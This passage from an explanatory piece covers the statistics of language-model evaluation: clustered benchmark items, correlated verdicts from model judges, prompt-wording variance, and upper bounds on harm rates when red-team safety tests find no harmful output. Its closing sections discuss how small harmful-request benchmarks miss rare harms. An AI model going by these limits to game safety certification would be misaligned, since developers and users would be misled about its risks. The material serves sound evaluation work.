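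An earlier version of Qiu's analysis overstated how well the correction worked. GSM-Symbolic has templates at several difficulty levels derived from the same original problem. Qiu first divided the templates at random within each level, so most of the original problems in the pilot also appeared in the evaluation in another form. Splitting the data by original problem instead left the results for pass@1 unchanged but lowered coverage for pass@16 from 80 to 76 percent with 10 templates. Some of that drop may have come from having fewer original problems in the pilot.

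### A good fit does not prove shared sources

Qiu also applied the formula to MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems with no record of shared sources. The problems fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. Qiu drew sets of problems from only 12 combinations at a time and treated each combination as a cluster. With an estimated ρ of 0.40, the formula predicted a standard deviation 3.14 times as large, reasonably close to the measured 2.87. Widening the intervals accordingly raised coverage from 58 to 95 percent.

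When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels the same in every set, naive intervals had 99 percent coverage. The scores had varied because some sets contained more hard problems than others. The formula fits any grouping that accounts for part of the variance, so a correlation among problems with the same subject and level does not show that they share a source. To attribute the correlation to shared sources, a researcher should first fix the mix of subjects and difficulty levels, then estimate ρ for the sources that still vary.

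When Qiu adjusted for task difficulty on SWE-bench Verified, the typical ρ between tasks from the same repository fell from 0.034 to 0.012. Much of the apparent repository effect arose because some repositories have harder tasks.

Kotawala examined the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala called a gap unresolved if the benchmark was too small to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size. Four gaps were unresolved when Kotawala treated the questions as independent, and six were when Kotawala clustered them by subject. The higher count is relevant to whether the ranking would hold in subjects that the benchmark does not include. If a new version would cover the same 14 subjects, clustering by subject exaggerates the uncertainty because the subjects are fixed.

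### 5,180 questions from 118 rules

Some benchmarks consist almost entirely of variants. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can recommend repairs for industrial equipment such as boilers and air-conditioning units. Its questions come from 118 rules in which engineers had listed the sensor readings that indicate a fault and the appropriate responses. A program turned these rules into multiple-choice questions, including 5,180 that ask for the most relevant action, about 44 per rule.

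De Silva and colleagues report an average correlation (ρ) of 0.896 between questions from the same rule. This gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size (n_eff) of about 130, slightly more than the number of rules.

Their other results point to a much weaker correlation. If ρ were 0.9, a model would get almost all or almost none of each rule's questions right, and its accuracy would have a standard deviation of more than 40 percentage points between rules. The actual standard deviation averaged 22 points, and a model got all or none of a rule's questions right in only 7.3 percent of cases. With chance variation subtracted, these figures imply a ρ of roughly 0.2 and an n_eff of about 500. The confidence intervals that De Silva and colleagues calculated from rule-level results are 3.2 times as wide as the naive ones. This corresponds to a design effect of about 10, which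 supports the higher n_eff.

The finding that the leading models cannot be separated does not depend on either estimate of ρ. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within one percentage point of one another when every type of equipment had equal weight. De Silva and colleagues compared accuracy rule by rule, with each rule as one observation, and found no significant difference between any two of the four leading models (p = 0.51 for the top two). Even a naive test that counted all 5,180 questions as independent gave p = 0.15 for the top two.

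Generating more questions from the same rules would do little to separate these models. With a ρ of 0.2, questions from 118 rules can never provide more information about a model's accuracy than roughly 590 independent questions, so ranking the models more precisely would require new rules.

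## Repeated answers and reworded prompts from one model

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers often collect several answers to each question and average them or take the majority, which is much easier than writing new questions. They may also reword the prompt to check whether a result depends on the phrasing. Repeating and rewording both yield more data from the same questions, but they reduce different parts of the error.

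### Ten verdicts on each response

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how strongly repeated answers are correlated. They used language models as judges to decide whether other models' responses to questions agreed with a reference answer. Human annotators had already made the same decisions. Each of seven open-weight models judged 250 responses ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 verdicts.

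Here each response is a cluster of ten verdicts. Zhang and Martinez calculated ρ separately for correct and incorrect responses. If they had pooled the two groups, a judge that was always right would have had a ρ of 1, simply because it accepted every correct response and rejected every incorrect one.

On the benchmark's balanced split, where half of the responses are correct, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93 for every combination of judge and prompt, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The table gives the results for the benchmark's standard prompt. The last two columns assume that ρ stays the same when a judge gives more verdicts.

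| Judge | ρ | n_eff of 10 verdicts | n_eff of 20 verdicts | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-1b-it | 0.885 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.503 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.711 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.812 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.804 | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 0.878 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.717 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |

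With a ρ of 0.8, ten verdicts on each of 150 responses (1,500 in total) provide about as much information on a judge's error rate as 183 independent verdicts. Judging 1,500 different responses once each would take the same number of verdicts, and all of them would be independent.

A high ρ means that a judge, accurate or not, nearly always gives the same verdict when asked again, so repeating the question rarely corrects a mistake. Larger models were no less prone to this than small ones. Zhang and Martinez also had the judges rate the difficulty of each decision, to see whether difficulty explained the correlation. Accounting for those ratings removed at most 35 percent of the excess variance, partly because the judges rated almost every decision as easy.

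They don't claim that these values of ρ hold for other tasks, commercial models, or other levels of randomness in a model's word choice.

### What repetition measures well

An n_eff of 1.2 per response applies to a claim about the judge's error rate on responses of this kind. For a claim about one particular response, ten verdicts have an effective sample size of ten. Repeated verdicts give a good estimate of the propensity, π, which is the probability that this judge accepts this response when given this prompt. The standard error of that estimate after m verdicts is √(π(1 − π)/m). For a response the judge accepts 70 percent of the time, that is about 14 percentage points with 10 verdicts and 4.6 with 100.

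A model's propensity to answer a question wrongly matters when that question is important in itself. A pharmacy whose chatbot gets the same question about two common drugs thousands of times a year will want to know how often the answer is wrong, and repeating that question is the right way to find out.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between answers to one question prediction noise, and the variation due to the choice of questions data noise. For n questions with m answers each, the variance of the average is

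Var(Ȳ) = (1/n) × [ Var(π) + E[π(1 − π)]/m ]

Var(π) is the data noise, and repetition doesn't affect it. If σ² is the variance of a single answer, Var(π) equals ρσ² and the prediction noise equals (1 − ρ)σ². When ρ is 0.8, unlimited repetition removes only a fifth of the variance and narrows the confidence interval by about 11 percent. Repetition can be more useful for comparing two models on the same questions, because subtracting their scores cancels much of the data noise but none of the prediction noise.

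### The beta-binomial model

A researcher without human labels can also try to infer a judge's error rates from its repeated verdicts, using a latent class model. The researcher assumes that every response belongs to one of two hidden classes, correct or incorrect, and finds the error rates that best explain the verdicts. The false acceptance rate, ε₀, is the probability that the judge accepts an incorrect response. The false rejection rate, ε₁, is the probability that it rejects a correct one.

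Zhang and Martinez propose a version that allows for correlation. It describes the verdicts on each response in three steps:

1. The response is correct with probability q and incorrect with probability 1 − q.
2. The response receives its own propensity π, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The mean μ is 1 − ε₁ for a correct response and ε₀ for an incorrect one.
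3. The judge gives m verdicts, each of which accepts the response with probability π, independently of the others.

The number of acceptances, k, then follows a beta-binomial distribution within each class:

π ~ Beta(μs, (1 − μ)s), with s = (1 − ρ)/ρ

k ~ Binomial(m, π)

The variance of π is μ(1 − μ)ρ. When ρ is close to 0, all responses in a class have nearly the same propensity. When ρ is close to 1, nearly every propensity is close to 0 or 1, so the judge's repeated verdicts on a response almost always agree. The variance of the acceptance rate k/m is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the verdicts were independent. This factor is called the design effect.

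The older binomial model omits the second step and gives every response in a class the same propensity. If the false acceptance rate is 15 percent, the binomial model gives a probability of about 6 in a billion that a judge accepts an incorrect response ten times out of ten. The beta-binomial model with a ρ of 0.75 gives a probability of about 7 percent.

### Why the binomial model is biased

Correlation usually makes intervals too narrow without shifting the estimate. In a latent class model it also shifts the estimate, because the model uses agreement between verdicts as evidence that they are right.

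Suppose a judge always repeats its first verdict. It grades 1,000 responses, of which 300 are correct, with a false acceptance rate of 15 percent and a false rejection rate of 10 percent. It therefore accepts 270 correct and 105 incorrect responses and rejects the other 625, all unanimously. Under the binomial model, unanimous mistakes are practically impossible, so fitting it gives an estimate of 375 correct responses and no judge errors.

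Zhang and Martinez tested 42 combinations of seven judges, three prompts and two splits of the benchmark, and the binomial model underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all of them. Its 95 percent intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. The combinations reuse the same judges and responses, so they are not 42 independent tests, but simulations with known error rates gave the same result. With a ρ of 0.9 and a true error sum of 25 percentage points, the binomial estimate was 22 points too low, whether the judge gave three verdicts or twenty.

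The beta-binomial model did much better on the balanced split, where its intervals for the false acceptance rate had 90 percent coverage. But they were also about twelve times as wide, at 53 percentage points on average. A researcher can't learn much about the judge from an interval that wide, which might run from 10 to 63 percent.

### Why estimating ρ takes five verdicts

If the verdicts on a response are interchangeable, all their information is in the number of acceptances, which ranges from 0 to m. The data therefore determine m + 1 probabilities, only m of which are free because they must add up to 1. The beta-binomial model has four unknowns: q, ε₀, ε₁ and ρ.

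Three verdicts per response give three equations for four unknowns, which is too few. Four verdicts give four equations, but they aren't linear and can have two solutions. In an example from Zhang and Martinez, half of the responses are correct, the false acceptance rate is 15 percent, the false rejection rate is 10 percent and ρ is 0.5. With four verdicts, the data would be the same if 25 percent of the responses were correct, those error rates were 38 and 5 percent, and ρ was 0.71. However many responses were collected, it would be impossible to determine which solution was right without a fifth verdict on each. Zhang and Martinez prove that five verdicts are enough for almost all values of the unknowns.

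The extra verdicts are needed to estimate ρ. Three verdicts are enough if ρ is known, or two if humans have labelled a random sample of the responses.

Even when ρ can be estimated, the estimate may still be poor. In simulations with 250 responses and ten verdicts each, the beta-binomial intervals for the error sum had 95 percent coverage when ρ was 0.25, 88 percent when it was 0.5, and 56 percent when it was 0.75. Most of the judges in the table had a ρ above 0.7. The simulations used a different type of interval from the benchmark study, so the coverage figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the method is least reliable for very consistent judges. If ρ equals 1, extra verdicts repeat the first and add no information.

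The same simulations show how repetition affects the accuracy of the verdicts. The table gives the share of responses classified correctly at different values of ρ, with the error rates held constant.

| Method | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 86.3% | 86.5% | 86.4% | 86.2% | 86.5% |
| Majority of ten | 99.6% | 92.7% | 88.5% | 86.7% | 86.5% |

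The beta-binomial model also relies on the assumption that the judge accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones, because without labels the model would fit the verdicts equally well with the two classes swapped. On the harder split, this assumption was false in the seven settings where judges had no reference answer, and coverage for the false acceptance rate fell to 57 percent.

A few human labels can improve an estimate more than thousands of verdicts. In another simulation, a judge accepted 65 percent of correct responses and 45 percent of incorrect ones. An estimate of the share of correct responses based on 50 human labels alone had a typical error of 6.5 percentage points. Adding ten verdicts on each of 500 responses reduced the error only to 6.4 points. With a much better judge, which accepted 90 percent of correct responses and 15 percent of incorrect ones, adding the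 verdicts reduced the error from 6.8 to 3.7 points.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Repeating a prompt can't show how much the result depends on its wording, because the wording stays the same. Herbert Clark described the same problem in psychology in 1973. In what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, researchers test people on a few words, calculate their statistics as if no other words existed, and then draw conclusions about language in general.

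*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Suppose that people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them, and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. Another picks different words and finds that people spell the verbs significantly better. Each result holds for the words tested and would recur with new participants, but neither shows anything about nouns and verbs in general. Testing more people on the same words would only make both experimenters more confident.

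Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that ignoring the variation between words could, in extreme cases, raise the false positive rate to at least ten times the intended level. Clark's remedy was to calculate two test statistics, F₁ from the variation between participants and F₂ from the variation between words, and combine them:

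min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂)

The result is smaller than either statistic, so it is large only if the effect is consistent across both people and words. Forster and Dickinson found the test very conservative when words vary little. Psychologists later disputed whether the test was always necessary. According to lecture slides by Schuurman (2011), Raaijmakers and colleagues argued that F₁ is enough if the experimenter carefully matches the words in the two conditions, or counterbalances them so that each word appears in both. A researcher can apply the same idea to language models by giving two models identical prompts, which cancels any wording effect they share.

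### Two ways to ask GPT-4 to count

Ball and colleagues applied Clark's argument to GPT-4, then a leading model. They asked it how many times "mango" appeared in a random list of mangoes and peaches, with 500 new lists for each condition. They used two prompts, one with the question before the list and one with it after.

| Length of list | Correct, question first | Correct, list first |
|---|---|---|
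| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% |

For lists of 20 items, the naive 95 percent interval for accuracy is 44 to 53 percent with the question first and 72 to 80 percent with the list first. Either interval would be reasonable for its own prompt, but neither describes how well GPT-4 could count. Replacing the fruit names with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy from 48.2 to 29.6 percent. When GPT-4 multiplied a two-digit number and a four-digit number, even swapping their order changed accuracy from 69 to 80 percent.

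GPT-4 is several generations old, so the accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on them. If the two wordings are treated as a sample of those the researcher could have used, the accuracies for lists of 20 are only two observations, 28 points apart. Their average, 62 percent, has an estimated standard error of 14 points, as if it came from about 12 independent trials instead of 1,000. With just two wordings, that standard error is itself very imprecise. Ball and colleagues therefore describe the usual margin of error as a lower bound, and suggest generating rewordings automatically to estimate the uncertainty it leaves out.

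### One wording and one judge for every item

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, carries out this suggestion and extends it to the choice of judge. In a typical evaluation, one wording and one judge model apply to every item, so they act as common factors. Leaving out the randomness setting, the variance of an average over n items, V wordings, J judges and R repetitions is roughly

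Var(Ȳ) = σ²_item/n + σ²_wording/V + σ²_judge/J + σ²_item×wording/(nV) + σ²_item×judge/(nJ) + σ²_wording×judge/(VJ) + σ²_rest/(nVJ) + σ²_repeat/(nVJR)

The terms with a × are interactions. For example, σ²_item×judge is large if judges disagree about which items deserve a pass, even if they pass the same number. Adding items reduces every term with an n in its denominator, but doesn't affect the wording, judge, and wording×judge terms. Repetition reduces only the last term.

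A naive standard error shrinks towards zero as n grows, while these three terms stay the same, so coverage gets worse with more data. Messing showed this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Three judge models scored every match under five wordings. Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording as the truth and repeatedly drew samples of matches. Naive intervals from a single combination had about 95 percent coverage with 100 matches, but just under 80 percent with 2,000. The corrected intervals stayed at 95 percent or above.

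Small differences between combinations can cause this. If every match has a yes-or-no result, a standard deviation of only about 1.3 percentage points between combinations would lower coverage to about 80 percent at 2,000 matches and about 40 percent at 20,000.

The experiment is good evidence against the naive interval but weaker evidence for the corrected one, because the true value was the average over the same five wordings and three judges that Messing had used. It doesn't show how often the corrected interval would contain an average over new wordings or judges.

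### How much wording and judges matter

Messing also measured the separate components on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, with which Messing is affiliated. Three judges classified 141 responses as safe or unsafe, using five wordings, three randomness settings and eight repetitions, a total of 50,760 calls. The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance of the overall safety rate under this design.

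| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Wording × judge | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |
| Repetition | under 0.5% |

Rewording the instructions hardly changed the average across judges, but it moved individual judges in different directions. An evaluation with only one judge would therefore be more sensitive to wording than the figure for wording alone suggests.

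Messing treats the three judges as fixed, because researchers choose them deliberately, and calculates their variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations by three. If the judges were a sample of those the researcher could have used, the usual divisor would be two, and the estimated variance between judges would be 50% larger.

The components imply that using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would take nine times as many calls and reduce the standard error by 49 percent. The full design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, would take 120 times as many calls as the simplest one but reduce the standard error by only another 5 percent.

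On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark scored with an answer key rather than a judge, the best plan was instead to add questions first and, once all 200 in the pool were used, to add wordings, because questions accounted for the largest share of the variance. With a large budget, the typical error of Messing's method was half that of a plan that asked every question three times in one wording. Naive intervals had 91 to 93 percent coverage, and the corrected ones had at least 98 percent.

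### Why wording is cheap to sample

A researcher who wants to treat the model as a random factor needs more models, and only a limited number exist. New wordings take little effort to produce, because a language model can write dozens in a minute, and using them doesn't have to increase the number of calls.

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly on average, and its accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between wordings. If a researcher asks 10,000 questions in one wording, the standard error of the estimated average accuracy across wordings is about 3.0 points. If the researcher splits the same questions at random among ten wordings, the standard error falls to about 1.0 point, and the effective sample size (n_eff) rises from about 175 to about 1,500.

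An analyst can estimate the variance between wordings from the same data, in the same way as the variance between models. With ten wordings and an estimated standard deviation of 3 points, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2.1 to 5.5 points.

A small pilot can show whether the effort is worthwhile. Messing estimates that 30 items, two wordings and three repetitions (180 calls, costing less than a dollar) are enough to identify the largest source of variance. A good confidence interval requires more data than this. With only three wordings, even the corrected intervals may contain the true value just 80 to 90 percent of the time, unless the analyst sets their width by simulating new data from the fitted model.

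### Which wordings belong to the population

Researchers who sample wordings have to define the population they sample from. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, show how much can depend on that definition. They used ten prompts to ask 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, and collected 100 responses for each combination of model and prompt. An automated system scored the originality of the ideas. The table shows how much of the variance in individual responses came from each source.

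| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model × prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated sampling | 11% | 34% |

For a claim about one model and prompts of this kind, these shares imply an average ρ of about 0.82 for originality and 0.31 for the number of ideas. A hundred responses to a single prompt therefore give about as much information as 1.2 independent responses for originality and 3.2 for the number of ideas.

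Four of the ten prompts made only minor changes to a basic prompt, such as different phrasing or added spelling mistakes, and had about the same originality scores as the original. Most of the variation came from prompts that changed the instructions, for example by telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. If Haase and colleagues had used only the minor variations, the prompt's share of the variation in originality would have been far smaller than 36 percent.

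At the other end of the range, Messing used five wordings that a language model wrote by rephrasing a single instruction to keep the same meaning. Messing considers the resulting estimate of prompt sensitivity a lower bound, because researchers writing their own prompts would probably differ more. The five rephrasings also form a cluster, since they share a model and an original instruction, and they can't show how much the results would change with a different original instruction.

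Accuracy can still vary when the population is restricted to prompts with the same meaning. Putting the list before the question is the same request to a human reader, but it shifted GPT-4's accuracy by 28 points. Ball and colleagues conclude that intuitions formed by dealing with people are a poor guide to which changes won't affect a model's answers.

The correction also assumes that nobody chose the wording for its results. An interval based on randomly sampled wordings doesn't account for someone trying hundreds of them and selecting one that gave the desired answer. Messing cites a study by Baumann and colleagues of 2,361 hypothesis tests on data labelled by language models. Changing the model, prompt or settings led to wrong conclusions in 31 percent of cases, and someone who deliberately picked the configuration could reverse 68 percent of the statistically significant effects.

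In some applications the population of wordings is clear. A company that always sends its model the same instructions can treat that wording as fixed and leave variance between wordings out of the standard error. If customers phrase the requests themselves, the company can sample randomly from its logs, which reflect how often each phrasing is used. A benchmark designer who wants to measure a general ability has no such logs and should state which rewordings the confidence interval covers.

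## Safety tests that find no harmful output

Before releasing a language model, developers send it requests for harmful help, such as writing malware, and count how often it complies. Sometimes the model refuses every request. The naive standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed compliance rate and n is the number of prompts, is then zero, so the confidence interval has no width however many prompts the test used. A clustered standard error is also zero, because no result deviates from the average.

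### The rule of three

Medical researchers have the same problem with complications that have not yet occurred. In their 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", Hanley and Lippman-Hand answered that observing zero events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero (recounted in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, 2026).

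If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound U is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 3 percent.

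If a safety test finds no harmful output in 520 prompts, the upper bound on the rate of harmful output is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. Lowering the bound below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 prompts, all without harmful output. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives this sample size for the same formula, applied to false alarms from detectors of AI-written text. The formula requires independent trials and a sample size fixed in advance. Testers who decide whether to continue after seeing results need a different method.

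Adding up such bounds exaggerates the risk, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a model passes ten tests, each using 520 independent prompts to check for a different kind of harm. The ten bounds add up to 5.7 percent. But the probability that all ten tests are clean depends almost entirely on the sum of the ten harm rates, and that sum has an upper bound of only 0.58 percent.

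### What a clean result can establish

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks which claims a test that finds no harmful output can support. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company. The table shows the probability of what Kaur calls false certification, in which a model with harm rate p produces no harmful output in n independent trials. This probability is (1 − p)ⁿ.

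| True harm rate | n = 250 | n = 520 | n = 2,100 | n = 5,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100. Tests of this size can detect harms that occur once in a hundred requests but would usually miss ones that occur once in ten thousand.

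Kaur also measures how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible harm rates, one half the other. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as probable at a rate of 0.5 percent as at 1 percent, but only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent. For the two lower rates, a single harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean result, because it is 1.5 times as probable at the higher rate. Kaur therefore concludes that safety benchmarks have some value but provide little evidence about rare harms.

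A result with no failures can count heavily in a model's favour but still be hard to obtain. A model with a harm rate of 0.5 percent would pass 520 prompts without a failure only about 7 percent of the time. If that rate is acceptable, a model can be acceptable and still be unlikely to pass every prompt.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data than showing that one model's rate of harmful output is below a given limit. OpenAI makes a comparative claim when it describes GPT-6 Astra as responding more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests. By Kaur's calculation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a reduction from 1 to 0.5 percent requires about 3,700 independent prompts for each model, whereas 299 prompts with no harmful output are enough to bound one model's rate below 1 percent.

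Kaur argues that for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, no feasible benchmark could even double the odds in favour of the lower rate. This assumes a limit of 100,000 independent prompts. The number of prompts is a weak reason for that limit, because software can generate and send far more, but making them independent is much harder.

The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate misuse.

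### Fifty-two families of ten prompts

Test designers often write a few dozen harmful requests and produce several versions of each. Suppose the 520 prompts are 52 requests with 10 versions each, and ρ is 0.1 between responses to versions of the same request. The design effect is then 1.9, and n_eff is about 274. With 274 as the sample size, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.1 percent.

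Kaur describes this substitution as a rough approximation and prefers the beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own harm rate. Under that model, the probability that all ten responses in a family are harmless is

P₀ = Πⱼ [1 − sp/(s + j)], for j = 0, …, 9, with s = (1 − ρ)/ρ = 9

Each factor is the probability that the next response is harmless when the previous j were harmless. The first response is harmful with probability p. After nine harmless responses, the tenth is harmful with probability p/2, because the model probably handles that family of prompts well. Setting P₀⁵² to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of 0.82 percent, the same bound that about 364 independent prompts would give.

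The two results differ because n_eff describes the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the probability of seeing no harmful output. When harm is rare, families with at least one harmful output average about 1.4, and 520/1.4 is roughly 364. The variance squares each family's total, which gives extra weight to families with several harmful outputs, so the design effect is 1.9 instead of 1.4.

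| ρ within families | n_eff | Bound from n_eff | Beta-binomial bound | Chance of a clean test at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% | 0.57% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 274 | 1.1% | 0.82% | 2.6% |
| 0.3 | 141 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% | 2.0% | 22% |
| 1 | 52 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 59% |

Kaur advises against putting n_eff into an exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval, because that interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials. The problem is more obvious when a test finds some harm. Four harmful outputs in 520 prompts would become 2.1 in 274, but a binomial count must be a whole number.

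The beta-binomial bound isn't exact either, because ρ alone doesn't determine the probability that a test finds no harmful output. Suppose that in a tenth of the families all ten responses are always the same, either harmless or harmful, while in the others they are independent. The correlation is again 0.1, but the bound is 0.63 percent. If harmful outputs instead tend to come in pairs, the bound is just over 1 percent. For families of equal size, substituting n_eff gives roughly the highest bound possible for a given ρ, so it is a conservative choice.

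Adding new requests lowers the beta-binomial bound more than adding versions of the existing ones. With 5,200 prompts, the bound falls from 0.82 to 0.25 percent if the prompts are 100 versions of each of the 52 requests, and to 0.08 percent if they are ten versions of each of 520 requests.

### A clean test cannot reveal ρ

An analyst normally estimates ρ by checking whether harmful outputs are concentrated in certain families, which is impossible when the test finds none. If the true harm rate is zero, the test will find no harmful outputs whatever ρ is, so the result fits every value of ρ equally well. The analyst also cannot tell a very low harm rate from a higher one confined to a few families that the test missed.

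Kaur's template for reporting safety tests includes a value for ρ, "estimated from the run, or an upper bound". ρ can't be estimated from a run that produces no harmful output, so only an upper bound is possible, and it has to come from outside the test.

One part of *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a study of the security of AI agents' stored memory, had no events in 141 trials. Treating the trials as independent gives an upper bound of 2.65 percent on the event rate, which earlier drafts of the paper presented as a headline result. However, the trials came from only nine effective configurations, and counting each configuration as one observation raises the bound to 29.9 percent.

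The study also calculates bounds from n_eff, which rise from 8.8 percent when ρ is 0.1 to 41.7 percent when ρ is 1. The 41.7 percent bound is higher than the 29.9 percent bound, although both assume that all trials in a configuration have the same outcome. It is higher because the configurations contributed different numbers of trials, which reduces n_eff to 5.4. But when ρ is 1 and the result is clean, each configuration counts as one clean observation regardless of its size, so the right count is nine.

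The researchers planned to test at least ten configurations and get an upper bound of no more than 20 percent. Ten configurations could not have met that target, because the upper bound would have been 28 percent even if none of them produced harmful output. Meeting it would have taken 16 configurations with no harmful output.

One option is to borrow ρ from an earlier model that failed some of the same prompts. Qiu's borrowed values worked well for average scores on maths and programming tasks, but poorly for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Safety tests also concern whether something happens at least once, and an older model's failures may follow a different pattern from a new model's rare failures.

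A more cautious alternative is to count each family as a single trial. For 52 clean families, this gives a bound of 5.6 percent, which is valid for any positive correlation within families if the families are independent. They may not be independent if one person or one language model wrote them all.

A cautious upper bound can lead to a poor decision. Suppose a buyer treats the upper bound of 5.6 percent as the model's harm rate and compares it with a competitor that failed 2 percent of several thousand independent prompts. The buyer would choose the competitor, even though the first model had no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds can mislead in this way, and recommends a Bayesian analysis with a prior based on everything known about the risk. The result then depends heavily on the prior, as it does when there are few clusters, so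 analysts should report how it changes under other reasonable priors.

### Four of 328 prompts

The unit of analysis also affects the result when a test does find harm. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, a document describing the model and its tests. Kaur reports that Anthropic used 328 prompts kept out of training, and that the model's response to four of them was more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95 percent interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

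Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to be counted, the four counted prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent of the total. The card did not include the exact number, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for the rate per response. Dividing the four prompts by 1,640 responses would mix units and could understate the rate of harmful responses by a factor of up to five.

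The share of prompts is relevant to someone who is willing to ask five times and needs only one harmful answer, while the share of responses describes what happens when a user asks once. Kaur notes that about half of the sampled responses were affected in one of the four cases, which suggests that harmful responses were concentrated in a few prompts.

### System cards in 2026

Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents, from the GPT-4 technical report to the Claude 4 system card, found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of them described how the observations depended on one another. Anthropic's 2026 system cards contain more detail, but not consistently.

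Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that 94.67 percent (± 0.73) of responses to harmful requests in seven languages were harmless through the programming interface and 99.53 percent (± 0.08) were harmless on the Claude website. The table does not include the number of prompts. If these are ordinary 95 percent margins, they correspond to about 3,600 independent responses in the first setting and 28,000 in the second. Readers can't tell whether the tests differed that much in size or whether Anthropic calculated the margins differently.

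A smaller test in the same card used 300 harmful requests about elections. Through the API, the model responded harmlessly to 99.67 percent (± 0.66), or all but one. On the website it had no failures, and Anthropic reported 100 percent with no margin. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent for the website's failure rate. Omitting that bound makes the website result look perfectly certain, unlike the result with one failure. In an October summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) again reported safe responses to all 300 harmful election requests without stating an upper bound.

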